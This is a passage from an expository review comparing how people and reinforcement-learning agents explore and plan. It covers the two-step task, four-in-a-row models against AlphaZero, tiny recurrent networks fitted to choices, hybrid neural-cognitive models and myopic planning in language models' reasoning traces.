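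The agent's training helps explain why it did not mix strategies as people do. The routes from actions to places were the same in every episode, so the network could build them into its weights over many episodes. In each new episode, it only had to learn which place gave the reward. The researchers also used a version of the task that gives model-based players a bigger advantage than the original does. In the original, people make a second choice after they arrive, and the rewards keep changing. The contrast between a purely model-based agent and people who mix strategies is therefore partly due to the difference in tasks.

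### Is the agent really model-based?

The 2016 paper warns that its pattern of staying and switching could be interpreted in other ways. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes that such agents learn to act well when they cannot see everything relevant to their situation. In the two-step task, the agent cannot see which place gives rewards, but it can estimate this from its past actions and rewards.

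An agent that did this would produce the model-based pattern without calculating a value for each place and planning from those values. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that X is the good place, then takes action 1, arrives at Y and gets a reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Y is the good place rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If the agent has learned to take action 2 whenever Y is probably better, it switches to action 2.

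A value learner changes its estimate most when a result is most unexpected, whereas a Bayesian learner changes its belief more when it is unsure. If a value learner with a learning rate of 0.5 expects X to pay 90% of the time and X fails to pay, its estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.45. A Bayesian learner that is 99% sure X is the good place becomes 92% sure after the same failure, because even the good place fails on 10% of visits. If it had been only 50% sure, the failure would have lowered its belief to 10%.

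In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) mostly fitted small networks to the choices of people and animals, but they also tested a meta-RL agent on a simplified two-step task. They measured how much the agent's preference between the two actions changed after each result and plotted that change against its earlier preference. The plot resembled the one for a Bayesian learner, not the ones for model-based learners fitted to the same agent. It also differed from the plots for animals doing the same task.

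The agent closely but not exactly matched Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian learner with a given preference always changes that preference by the same amount after a given result, whereas the agent's change also depended slightly on earlier trials. Before its training was complete, the agent did not closely resemble any of the known models. Ji-An and colleagues trained their own agent rather than re-examining the one from 2016. Their result does not call the pattern of staying and switching into question, but it undermines the use of that pattern as evidence of model-based planning.

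None of these agents shows how a person might come to mix the two strategies. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) reviews one possibility, an agent with two networks. Training pushes one network towards a simple default policy that works in many situations. The other learns to achieve the current goal but is penalised for departing from the default. On the two-step task, the default network produced the model-free pattern and the goal network produced the model-based one.

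## Do game-playing agents plan as people do?

The two-step task involves planning only a step or two ahead, so it cannot show how far ahead a player plans. Chess allows deep planning, but psychologists have struggled to build cognitive models that predict individual chess players' moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) introduced a game between these extremes. Researchers have since trained deep RL agents on it and compared how people and agents improve.

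In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. Players can use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which nobody has yet won, far more than most tasks in cognitive science have, but its rules take a minute to learn.

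### A model of the human player

The model of van Opheusden and colleagues begins with a quick judgement of a position. It counts five features for each player: closeness to the centre, two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row. The patterns of two and three count only if there is still room to complete a line of four. When black is to move, the value of the position is

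V = w_c(c_B − c_W) + C · Σ w_i B_i − Σ w_i W_i + noise

Here c_B and c_W measure how central each player's pieces are, B_i and W_i count how often pattern i appears for black and white, and the weights w set how much each feature counts. The constant C adjusts for whose turn it is, because a player about to move can win at once with three in a row, whereas the other player's three in a row can still be blocked. If black is about to move, each side has one three in a row, that pattern has a weight of 5 and C is 2, the patterns give black an advantage of 2 × 5 − 5 = 5.

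The model then improves on this judgement by best-first search, which always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In an example from the paper, black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model evaluates white's replies to the 2.3 move at 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that is worst for black, so the value of black's move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The 1.8 move now looks better, so the model extends that one next.

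To reduce the search, the model prunes any move whose value is more than a threshold below that of the best move. After each step, it stops searching with a fixed probability γ. If γ is 0.01, the search lasts 100 steps on average.

Two further mechanisms produce human-like mistakes. The model adds random noise to every evaluation, and before each move it drops some features at particular places on the board. With a drop rate of 0.2, it omits any given threat on one move in five. A dropped feature stays missing throughout the search for that move, so searching further does not restore it. The model can therefore represent overlooking a threat separately from not looking far enough ahead.

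### Estimating depth from choices

The model has ten parameters: five weights, C, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability, the drop rate and a small probability of moving at random. Fitting them is difficult because no simple formula gives the probability that the model will make a particular move. The researchers' method, inverse binomial sampling, runs the model on a position until it makes the same move as the player. If this takes K attempts, the estimated log-probability of the move is

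−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

A match on the first attempt scores 0, and a match on the fourth scores −1.83. The fitting program searches for the parameters that give the highest total score over all the player's moves.

The researchers then measure planning depth in the search trees that the fitted model builds. They define it as the length of the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both players that the model has found, so a depth of 6 means three moves by each player. This depth is a property of the model that best imitates a person's choices, and is not observed in the person directly.

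In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that were not used to fit it. With 25 empty squares, a random guess would be right 4% of the time. Observers who watched short stretches of play could distinguish people from the model only 55.4% of the time.

Besides testing the model's moves, van Opheusden and colleagues checked whether it searches as people do, using data they had not used to fit it. The size of the model's search tree helped predict how long people took over a move, with an average correlation of 0.351. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of ten people, and the squares the model visited in its search resembled the squares where the person looked, with a correlation of 0.535. These correlations are moderate, but there would be no reason to expect them from a model that only imitated moves.

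In a study of expertise, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 90-point lead means an expected score of about 63%. Their estimated planning depth grew by about one move, and they overlooked fewer features. According to the model, deeper planning added 36 points and better attention added 46, while slightly worse feature weights subtracted 6.6. These three quantities don't explain the rest of the gain.

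Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app gave a similar result for depth and attention. Unlike the laboratory players, the app users also improved their feature weights. Their weights were worse to begin with, so the laboratory players may have had little left to learn about what makes a good position.

The estimated planning depths, typically 4 to 6, are less certain than the increase with expertise. They exceed what players report and what earlier studies found. Noise accumulates along each line of play, so the model plans the first few moves more reliably than the later ones. It also stops searching at random, often long after further search could change its decision. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depths were lower. People's choices are not enough to determine how strict that rule should be, but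 depth increased with expertise across a range of settings.

A more direct test limited people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased with thinking time, as it should if it measures how much people search, but they played no better. In the model, this is because people overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. It isn't obvious why people would overlook more when they have more time, and the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

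### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero is a deep RL program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every legal move (the policy) and a prediction of the game's result (the value). AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which draws on both outputs.

The search consists of many simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates this new position, and the program includes the result in the average value of every move along the way. At each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

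score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c sets the importance of the policy. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a value of 0.20, a policy probability of 0.6 and 59 tries, so its score is 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.30. Move B has a value of 0.15, a probability of 0.1 and 9 tries, so its score is 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.25. The next simulation tries A because its score is higher. If B's probability were 0.2, its score would be 0.35 and the simulation would try B instead.

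After completing its allotted simulations, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often. During training, the policy output learns to predict how the search distributed its tries, and the value output learns to predict who won. The policy therefore learns to identify immediately the moves that the program previously needed a search to find.

| | Human model | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
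| Evaluates a position with | five weighted features | a neural network |
| Decides where to search by | following the best line found so far and pruning poor moves | combining average value with the policy |
| Combines later values by | assuming the best reply | averaging |
| Stops searching | at random | when it has used its budget |
| Researchers obtain its depth by | fitting the model to a person's moves | reading the agent's own search tree |

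### What makes AlphaZero strong at four-in-a-row?

Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on four-in-a-row and studied what made some of them stronger than others. For each agent, they measured value quality (how well the network's evaluations agree with the true values of positions), policy quality (how well its policy identifies good moves), and planning depth (how far ahead its search tree reaches). They could read all three from the agent's network and search, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues had to fit a cognitive model to people's choices.

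Of the three, policy quality contributed most to playing strength. For people, van Opheusden and colleagues found that depth, the drop rate and the quality of the feature weights together explained 56.7% of the variation in strength.

AlphaZero may still need its value output and planning, even though policy quality is important. If policy and value improve together, the one that tracks playing strength more closely gets most of the credit. The policy also learned from searches that relied on the value output, so a good policy is partly the product of planning and good evaluations earlier in training.

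Zheng and colleagues also varied the search budget and swapped components between agents, because correlations alone cannot show which component makes an agent strong. These experiments let them change one part while keeping the others fixed.

### Depth that grows for different reasons

Planning depth increases with experience in both people and AlphaZero, but the causes seem to differ. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute the increase in people to more search. Zheng and colleagues found that AlphaZero's depth grows even when its search budget is fixed. Its policy becomes more concentrated on a few moves, so it can search deeper with the same number of simulations.

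A simplified tree shows the size of this effect. Suppose an agent can examine 120 positions. If it considers ten moves at every turn, there are 10 positions one move ahead and 100 two moves ahead, which nearly uses up the budget. If it considers only three moves at every turn, there are 3, 9, 27 and 81 positions at successive depths, or 120 in total, so it can look four moves ahead instead of two with the same budget.

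Part of the evidence that people search more with practice comes from a memory experiment. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had practised the game and 19 who had not, then asked them to reconstruct the positions. The practised players were better at reproducing the features that the model uses. The researchers suggest that experts recognise these features more quickly and can therefore evaluate more positions in the same time. Players in the learning experiment also moved faster in later sessions, so their greater depth did not come from thinking for longer.

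However, both observations would also fit a person who had learned, like AlphaZero, which moves to ignore. The human model has no policy. It evaluates every legal move before pruning any, and selects moves for further search only by the value of the positions they lead to. If practice gives people an immediate sense of where to play, the model can only represent that improvement through some other parameter, possibly as a larger search tree. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that their method can distinguish depth from the weights of features in the model, and that depth is also related to expertise in alternative versions of the model. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that people use additional features, and a learned policy could raise the same difficulty.

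The contrast might also come from the way AlphaZero works. Its designers fix the number of simulations, so it cannot run more of them as it trains. Unlike the human model, it also never overlooks features at random, so it cannot make the improvement in attention that contributed most to people's progress. Finally, depth means something different in each case, because AlphaZero's depth comes from an actual search tree and a person's comes from a model that imitates them.

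An experiment could remove this last difference by fitting the human model to AlphaZero's moves. The researcher would know the agent's actual search depth and could check whether the model's estimate rises with it. If a more concentrated policy also raised the estimate while the search budget stayed fixed, the same error would be possible when the model is fitted to people. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) instead obtains search trees from the written reasoning of language models playing the same game.

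### Missing patterns and failed puzzles

An agent can win games without representing them as people do. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) tested whether agents trained on four-in-a-row represent the features of the human model. They trained a classifier to tell from a layer's activity whether a given pattern was on the board. The classifier could detect three in a row in an intermediate layer and in the part of the network that produces the value. According to the text, it could not detect two in a row, although the figure caption describes the network as having learned both patterns.

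The difference would make sense for a player that searches. Three in a row can win on the next move, whereas two in a row matters only because of what it may become. An agent can discover the importance of two in a row by looking ahead, without representing it separately. But whether a classifier detects a feature depends on the classifier and the layer, as it did in the StarCraft II agent. The researchers also decomposed the network's activity without specifying features in advance, and found components that responded to diagonal, vertical and horizontal patterns.

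The agents then attempted 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves by making a series of threats. They failed 45% of the puzzles. In one example, an agent blocked its opponent's pieces instead of building threats of its own.

This is less surprising than it seems, because "superhuman" means much less in this game than in chess or Go. The agents' eight best versions all had higher Elo ratings than the best human player, but their average lead was 90.4 points, about what laboratory players in the earlier study gained from five sessions of practice. Researchers introduced the game for experiments, so even its best human players have trained far less than a chess master.

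An agent may also fail a puzzle and still win the game. AlphaZero learns from who wins, not from how quickly, so its training doesn't favor a win in five moves over a certain win in ten. The researchers could check this by letting the agent play on against a perfect opponent from each puzzle it failed. If it still won, it had found a slower solution, and if it drew or lost, it had missed the win. Lin and colleagues also give no success rate for people on these puzzles, so the 45% measures a weakness in the agents, not a difference between them and people.

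In the version that Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) presented at a NeurIPS workshop under the same title, the failure rate is much higher: the agent failed 93% of puzzles. Such a large difference suggests that the workshop version used different puzzles, different agents or a stricter definition of success. If a puzzle has 20 empty squares, a random player would find a particular first move 5% of the time, so a 7% success rate is very low for a strong agent. It would be less surprising if the agent had to play the whole winning sequence, or if the puzzles were ones that the agents tended to fail.

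In both versions, the researchers tried to help the agent by adding a value function from the human model to its policy and value outputs. This function included the patterns of two that the agent seemed to lack. Puzzle accuracy improved by 13% in the earlier version and 15% in the workshop version. These figures could be percentage points or relative increases, and the difference is considerable:

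| | Success before | Success after, if the gain is in percentage points | Success after, if the gain is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 55% | 68% | 62% |
| Workshop version | 7% | 22% | 8% |

On either reading, the agent in the workshop version still fails more than three-quarters of the puzzles, so missing human features can be only part of the reason it fails. The improvement does show that the human model contains information the agent was not using effectively. To show that the information's human origin matters, the researchers would need to compare the human model with an equally simple value function not taken from a model of human play.

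### A network that chooses what to think about

AlphaZero's designers chose its search procedure, and training only taught the network to guide that search. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a meta-RL agent that has to learn the search procedure as well. Besides ordinary actions, it can take mental actions, which leave the world unchanged but return information, such as the reward at a future state. Each mental action slightly reduces the agent's reward, so the agent has to learn which ones to take and when to stop.

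Thinking is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Suppose the best route found so far is worth 6 points, and there is a 25% chance that looking at one more state will reveal a route worth 10. Looking adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 point on average, so the agent should look if doing so deducts half a point, but not if it deducts two.

Chen and colleagues compared the agent with people on a planning task in which players travel through a branching network of states and collect the reward at each. People had 15 seconds per trial and could see a state's reward only while looking directly at it, so an eye tracker recorded what they considered and in what order. This is a more direct record of planning than an estimate from their final choices.

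People and agents searched in similar ways. Both preferred states near the start and tended to move from a state to one that followed it or to an alternative at the same level. Among unexplored states, both favoured those on routes with more reward so far. They also looked more than once per trial at states one step from the start. A standard search algorithm with perfect memory would not need to do this, so Chen and colleagues suggest that both had a limited or noisy record of the search.

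Unlike the agent, people returned to the preceding state more often than chance would predict. They may have been retracing their steps after reaching the end of an unpromising route, which the agent was better at avoiding.

Some of the similarity comes from the design. The agent could not examine a state before examining the one that led to it, whereas people could examine states in any order. This rule forces the agent to search forward from the start and makes it more likely to examine early states. It does not explain why the agent favoured routes with higher rewards or returned to states it had already examined, so these behaviours are better evidence of a shared strategy.

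The agent's network also shows how it used each piece of information. When the agent discovered a positive reward in a state, it became more inclined to choose both that state and the one leading to it. A negative reward made it less inclined to choose that state but hardly affected the preceding one. This is reasonable when a player can avoid the bad state by choosing a better alternative. But the agent did the same when both alternatives were poor, where an exact calculation would have lowered the value of the preceding state. Chen and colleagues call these updates optimistic and found that they had little effect on the agent's behaviour. The eye-tracking data cannot show whether people make the same error.

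People in this task had to look at states to learn their rewards, so their eye movements reflect information gathering as well as planning. Chen and colleagues therefore turned to an experiment in which people imagined moving through a memorised loop of nine objects while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. When a trial started one object earlier, the same pattern of activity appeared after a constant delay, as would be expected if people were going through the objects in order. The agent's internal activity showed the same kind of delay, and the agent examined the next object in the loop 97% of the time. However, the researchers had withheld the rules for rewards and stopping from the agent so that it could not memorise the answers, and it could therefore do little else but work through the sequence.

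## What if no existing cognitive model fits?

The comparisons so far mostly rely on models that researchers wrote by hand, such as the Kalman filter for bandits and best-first search for four-in-a-row. A hand-written model can miss a regularity in the choices of the person, the agent or both, which distorts the comparison. On the restless bandit, for instance, leaving a habit out of the model lowers the estimate of directed exploration. A habit in only one player will therefore make the two seem to explore differently even if they don't, and a habit in both may lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that neither explores.

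Researchers can estimate how much a hand-written model misses by fitting a neural network to the same choices. The network has no built-in theory of the task and can learn almost any rule that links past choices and rewards to the next choice. If it predicts new choices much better than the hand-written model, the hand-written model has missed a predictable pattern in them.

### When the network finds little

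Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, applied this benchmark to a game with two slot machines. The game dictates the player's first four choices, then allows either one free choice or six. People's first free choice is harder to predict when they have six. The usual explanation is that they explore at random while they still have time to use what they learn, but their choices might only look random because the standard model is too simple. That model uses the difference in average reward between the machines and a bonus for the less familiar one. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven types of network on data from 1,392 people.

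| Correct predictions of the first free choice | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, without knowing who was playing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, knowing who was playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Networks that were not given the player's identity did hardly any better than the standard model. Once they could learn individual habits, they gained about two percentage points, in short and long games alike. They therefore found some structure that the model had missed, but it did not explain why choices in long games are less predictable. The remaining variation isn't necessarily random, because people may have had reasons that their recorded choices and rewards did not reveal.

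### Networks with one to four units

A large network that predicts well may be as hard to understand as the agent it is meant to explain. Ji-An and colleagues therefore used recurrent networks with very few units. Each unit holds one number that the network carries from trial to trial, much as a delta-rule model carries a value for each option. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a typical cognitive model has 2 to 10 parameters. The network can therefore learn many more ways of updating the numbers it carries.

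Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to individual animals and people in six tasks. Monkeys, rats and mice did three of them: a two-armed bandit whose better arm occasionally changes, the simplified two-step task, and a harder version in which the usual routes sometimes swap as well. People did a three-armed version of the changing bandit, the four-armed restless bandit and the original two-step task. For comparison, the researchers also fitted more than 30 classical models to the animals and more than ten to the people.

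In all the animal datasets, the networks predicted choices not used for fitting better than every classical model. Two units were enough for the changing bandit and the simplified two-step task, while the harder version needed four. Human choices were more complex, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted them best, but networks with two to four units still predicted them better than any classical model with the same number of variables. Some of the improvements were small.

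The researchers also trained the networks on simulated players with known rules, to check that the networks were not just fitting noise. The networks predicted these players as well as the true rules did, but no better.

The main practical limitation is the amount of data. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one player to outperform the classical models, but each person had completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny network to reproduce the teacher's predictions for one person. In a test on one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, a person's tiny network may partly reflect what the teacher learned from other people.

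### Reading a one-unit network

When a player has two actions, the state of a one-unit network amounts to a single preference, which Ji-An and colleagues express as the log-odds of choosing action 1:

L = ln(P(action 1) / P(action 2))

They plot the change in L after each trial against the value of L before the trial, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. The preference moves towards action 1 where a curve is above zero and stays the same where the curve crosses zero.

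Known learning rules produce different curves. Suppose one arm of a bandit pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. The table shows how much a player's preference changes after choosing arm 1. The preference runs from −1 (entirely for arm 2) to +1 (entirely for arm 1), and L is proportional to it. The value learner has a learning rate of 0.3 and treats the two arms as opposites.

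| Preference before the trial | Value learner, reward | Bayesian learner, reward | Value learner, no reward | Bayesian learner, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +0.57 | +0.28 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.57 | 0 | −0.57 |
| +0.9 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.27 | −0.28 |

After a reward, the value learner's changes in preference fall on a straight line, with the largest changes following the most surprising rewards, while the Bayesian learner's changes form an arch. After no reward, the value learner moves towards indifference, whichever arm it preferred. For the Bayesian learner, a lack of reward from arm 1 is evidence for arm 2.

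The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys behaved mostly like a value learner. Its preference drifted towards indifference when the monkey got no reward and changed most after surprising rewards. But its learning rate and its tendency to repeat a choice both depended on how strong the preference already was, and rewards favoured one action over the other. None of the classical models included these effects.

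### Applying the method to a meta-RL agent

A meta-RL agent outputs its own action probabilities, so Ji-An and colleagues could plot its preferences without first fitting a tiny network to its choices. They used A2C to train a network with 48 LSTM units on the simplified two-step task, with five random seeds. Each action led to its usual place 80% of the time. One place gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

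The agents earned an average of 0.64 rewards per trial. Choosing at random would earn 0.5, and a player who always knew the better place would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agents had therefore learned the task well, but we cannot tell from their score how they were solving it.

As described earlier, the agent's plot looked like a Bayesian learner's, not a model-based value learner's. The table above helps explain why these plots can separate strategies that look the same in a count of staying and switching. Suppose the agent strongly prefers action 2, takes it, reaches place 1 by the rare route, and gets no reward. A value learner's preference for action 2 would weaken from 0.9 to 0.63, while a Bayesian learner's would strengthen slightly. Both would probably choose action 2 again, so the count would be the same.

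The agent departs slightly from exact Bayesian inference, so its plot shows several parallel curves for each result. A one-variable model can produce only one curve per result, so the agent's preference did not capture everything it remembered. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes an attempt to build agents whose internal states correspond more closely to Bayesian beliefs.

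After an animal reached a reward by the rare route, the preference in the networks fitted to several rats and mice moved towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian learner's would move towards the action that usually leads to the rewarded place. Animals with a stronger shift towards indifference tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62), so it may be a useful strategy that the classical models leave out.

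Ji-An and colleagues could not make the same comparison with people, because their human participants did the original two-step task, which has drifting rewards and a second choice on every trial. Their results show that this agent learns differently from animals, but not whether it learns differently from people.

The half-trained agent resembled none of the hand-written models. A researcher who fitted only those models would still have found one that fit best, and could have reported that model's learning rate. The plot shows that this number would have meant little.

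### A hybrid model of human learning

The standard account of how people learn from rewards may also be wrong. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) studied 862 people on the restless bandit, the type of task Tuzsus and colleagues used to compare people with meta-RL agents. It first compared 48 hand-written models. The best one updated values by a delta rule, gradually decayed the values of unchosen options and adjusted for the last choice. The study then replaced parts of this model with neural networks, which allowed more kinds of information to influence learning at each stage.

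| Model | What determines an option's new value | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written model | the reward and the option's old value, by a delta rule | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | the same information, by any rule | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | the same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | the reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

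The scores come from 86 people whose choices the researchers had not used for fitting. The paper describes the scores as percentages of choices predicted correctly, but its formula gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to people's actual choices. Random guessing would score 25%.

RL-ANN could have learned any update rule, but it learned one close to the delta rule and performed almost no better. The problem was therefore the information available to the update, not its form. Models of this kind keep one running estimate per option, and people seem to remember more than that.

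The models differ in how they respond to rising and falling payoffs. Suppose one option pays 40 points and then 60, while another pays 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, a delta-rule model assigns final values of 52.5 to the first and 62.5 to the second, because its average still reflects the earlier payoff. People show the opposite preference and are more likely to stay with an option whose payoff has just risen. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this preference, but RL-ANN did not.

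Memory-ANN does not use the option's old value, so it never calculates a reward prediction error. It converts each reward directly into a value, and its memory determines how much a difference in reward changes that value. The component of the memory that varied most made the model more sensitive to rewards after large payoffs and less sensitive after small ones. This component also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers had not trained the model on response times.

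Part of Memory-ANN's advantage may come from adapting to differences between people. The hand-written model used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas a network with memory can pick up a person's style from their earlier choices and adjust its predictions. Eckstein and colleagues' further analyses indicate that this does not account for their main results, but they acknowledge it may contribute.

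*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 participants and found that a fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained learning best. Neither was a standard reinforcement learning process. But the best model can change with the task. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applied hybrid models to human and primate reversal learning and found that Context-ANN made the best predictions.

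### Were agents compared with the wrong account of people?

The comparison by Tuzsus and colleagues depends on a Kalman filter, which also keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff. Eckstein and colleagues did not include a Kalman filter among their 48 hand-written models, so they did not directly show that it fails. However, they found a pattern in people's choices that researchers using a Kalman filter could misinterpret.

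People often tried all four options in a row, once each. These cycles were about twice as common in people (an average of 5.37) as in simulations by RL-ANN (2.68). Memory-ANN came closer (4.62). The part of Memory-ANN that tracks past actions receives no information about rewards or uncertainty, so the cycles may be a routine that people follow regardless of what they know about each option.

A Kalman filter has no term for cycling through the options. Because cycling leads players back to options they have neglected, fitting the model to their choices could count it as directed exploration and raise φ, the bonus for uncertainty. People would still switch more often than the networks in the 2024 study, but the difference could be due to people's cycling rather than a weaker response to uncertainty in the networks. Researchers could test this by adding a cycling term to the Kalman filter and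 checking whether people's φ falls.

The evidence for richer memory partly supports instance-based models that learn from outcomes. In *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience*, people adjusted their preferences when asked to ignore certain past outcomes. An instance-based model could do this by leaving those outcomes out of the blend, whereas a delta-rule model has already merged them into its estimate. This evidence does not support the Carnegie Mellon group's models that imitate agents, because those models store actions but not outcomes.

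### Putting a discovered model into words

A discovered model may predict better than a hand-written one, but researchers still have to work out what its variables mean. Eckstein and colleagues call the main component of Memory-ANN's memory "reward sensitivity", and the response times support that interpretation. Other components change the position, range and steepness of the curve that converts rewards into values, and are harder to name. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the strategies that recurrent networks find as "often onerous to interpret" and searches for short programs instead, balancing effectiveness against simplicity.

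Sometimes a network leads researchers to a rule that they can write down. In the two-unit network that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to a monkey, the value of an unrewarded action moved towards the value of the other action, not towards zero:

Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₀(Q_other − Q_chosen)

If the chosen action has a value of 0.8, the other 0.4, and α₀ is 0.25, the chosen action's value falls to 0.7. Adding this rule to a classical model made its predictions nearly as good as the network's. The researchers also recovered the rule by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple equation that reproduces the network's behaviour. Anyone can then fit this equation to a person or an agent and compare the value of α₀. D’Ambrogio (2026) also uses symbolic regression to turn the learned parts of hybrid models into equations.

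Models discovered separately for each player are harder to compare because they may have no variables in common. The first unit of a network fitted to a person may not mean the same as the first unit of one fitted to an agent. Ji-An and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting preferences between actions, which have the same meaning for every player, but a single plot is enough only when one preference captures the whole state. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) instead uses AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and improves computer programs, to find models of people and language models playing against bots. The researchers compared the simplest of the best programs for each and concluded that the stronger language models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents. Code is easier to read than network weights, but the researchers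 still had to decide which parts of the programs corresponded.

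## Does the method work on language models trained with reinforcement learning?

A StarCraft II or four-in-a-row agent starts training with random weights, so its habits come from its rewards and the design of its network. A language model learns a great deal from people before it receives any reward. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They usually then fine-tune it on example answers before training it with rewards. The rewards may come from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

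If a language model explores or plans as people do, it may therefore have learned to do so from text. Reward training also depends heavily on what the model can already do. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained small models on known mixtures of data and found that reward training amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that applied the same reward training to three versions of one model. The ordinary version began to improve after about 40 steps. A version that already produced the target answer fairly often improved at once, and a version prepared to avoid that answer never improved much.

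But a model can still learn from reward when to use a skill it acquired earlier. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models already had several reasoning patterns and learned from reward to choose the one that suited each problem. A single behaviour can therefore result from both stages of training.

Many language models also differ from the earlier agents by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can fit a cognitive model to this text as well as to the final choice.

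### Search trees from written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reports on 27 language models that played four-in-a-row against one another. Complete reasoning was available for only 14 of them, which gave 9,696 traces. Another language model, GPT-5, arranged the moves discussed in each trace into a tree. If a trace considers move A, two possible replies to A, and move B without any replies, the tree starts with two branches, A and B, and only A leads to further moves.

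To check GPT-5's trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. The two versions were identical for 75% of the traces and had the same maximum depth for 98.6%. Where the trees differed, the median error was one move.

The researchers fitted cognitive models to 13 language models: four versions of DeepSeek, three of Qwen3, two each of GLM and Kimi-K2, and GPT-OSS-120B, counted twice because it played at two levels of reasoning effort. They excluded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because it produced fewer than 20 usable trees. The study does not describe the models' training, and it links only DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, by citing its developers' paper on the subject. Most of the others probably had such training too, since it is a common way to produce reasoning models, but the study does not compare models with and without it.

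### Three ways to use a tree

The cognitive models score board positions with the features from the human model of van Opheusden and colleagues. They differ in how they use the tree:

- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move.
- The myopic model scores only the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
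- The discounted model mixes the two. At each step, it gives a weight of 1 − γ to the position itself and γ to what follows.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3 points, but the trace includes a reply that would reduce this to −1. Move B leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply would reduce to 1. A softmax function turns the values into probabilities.

| Cognitive model | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
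|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.56 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.44 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |

The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models. Only the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the full-tree model was right. The fitted γ was close to zero every time. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did.

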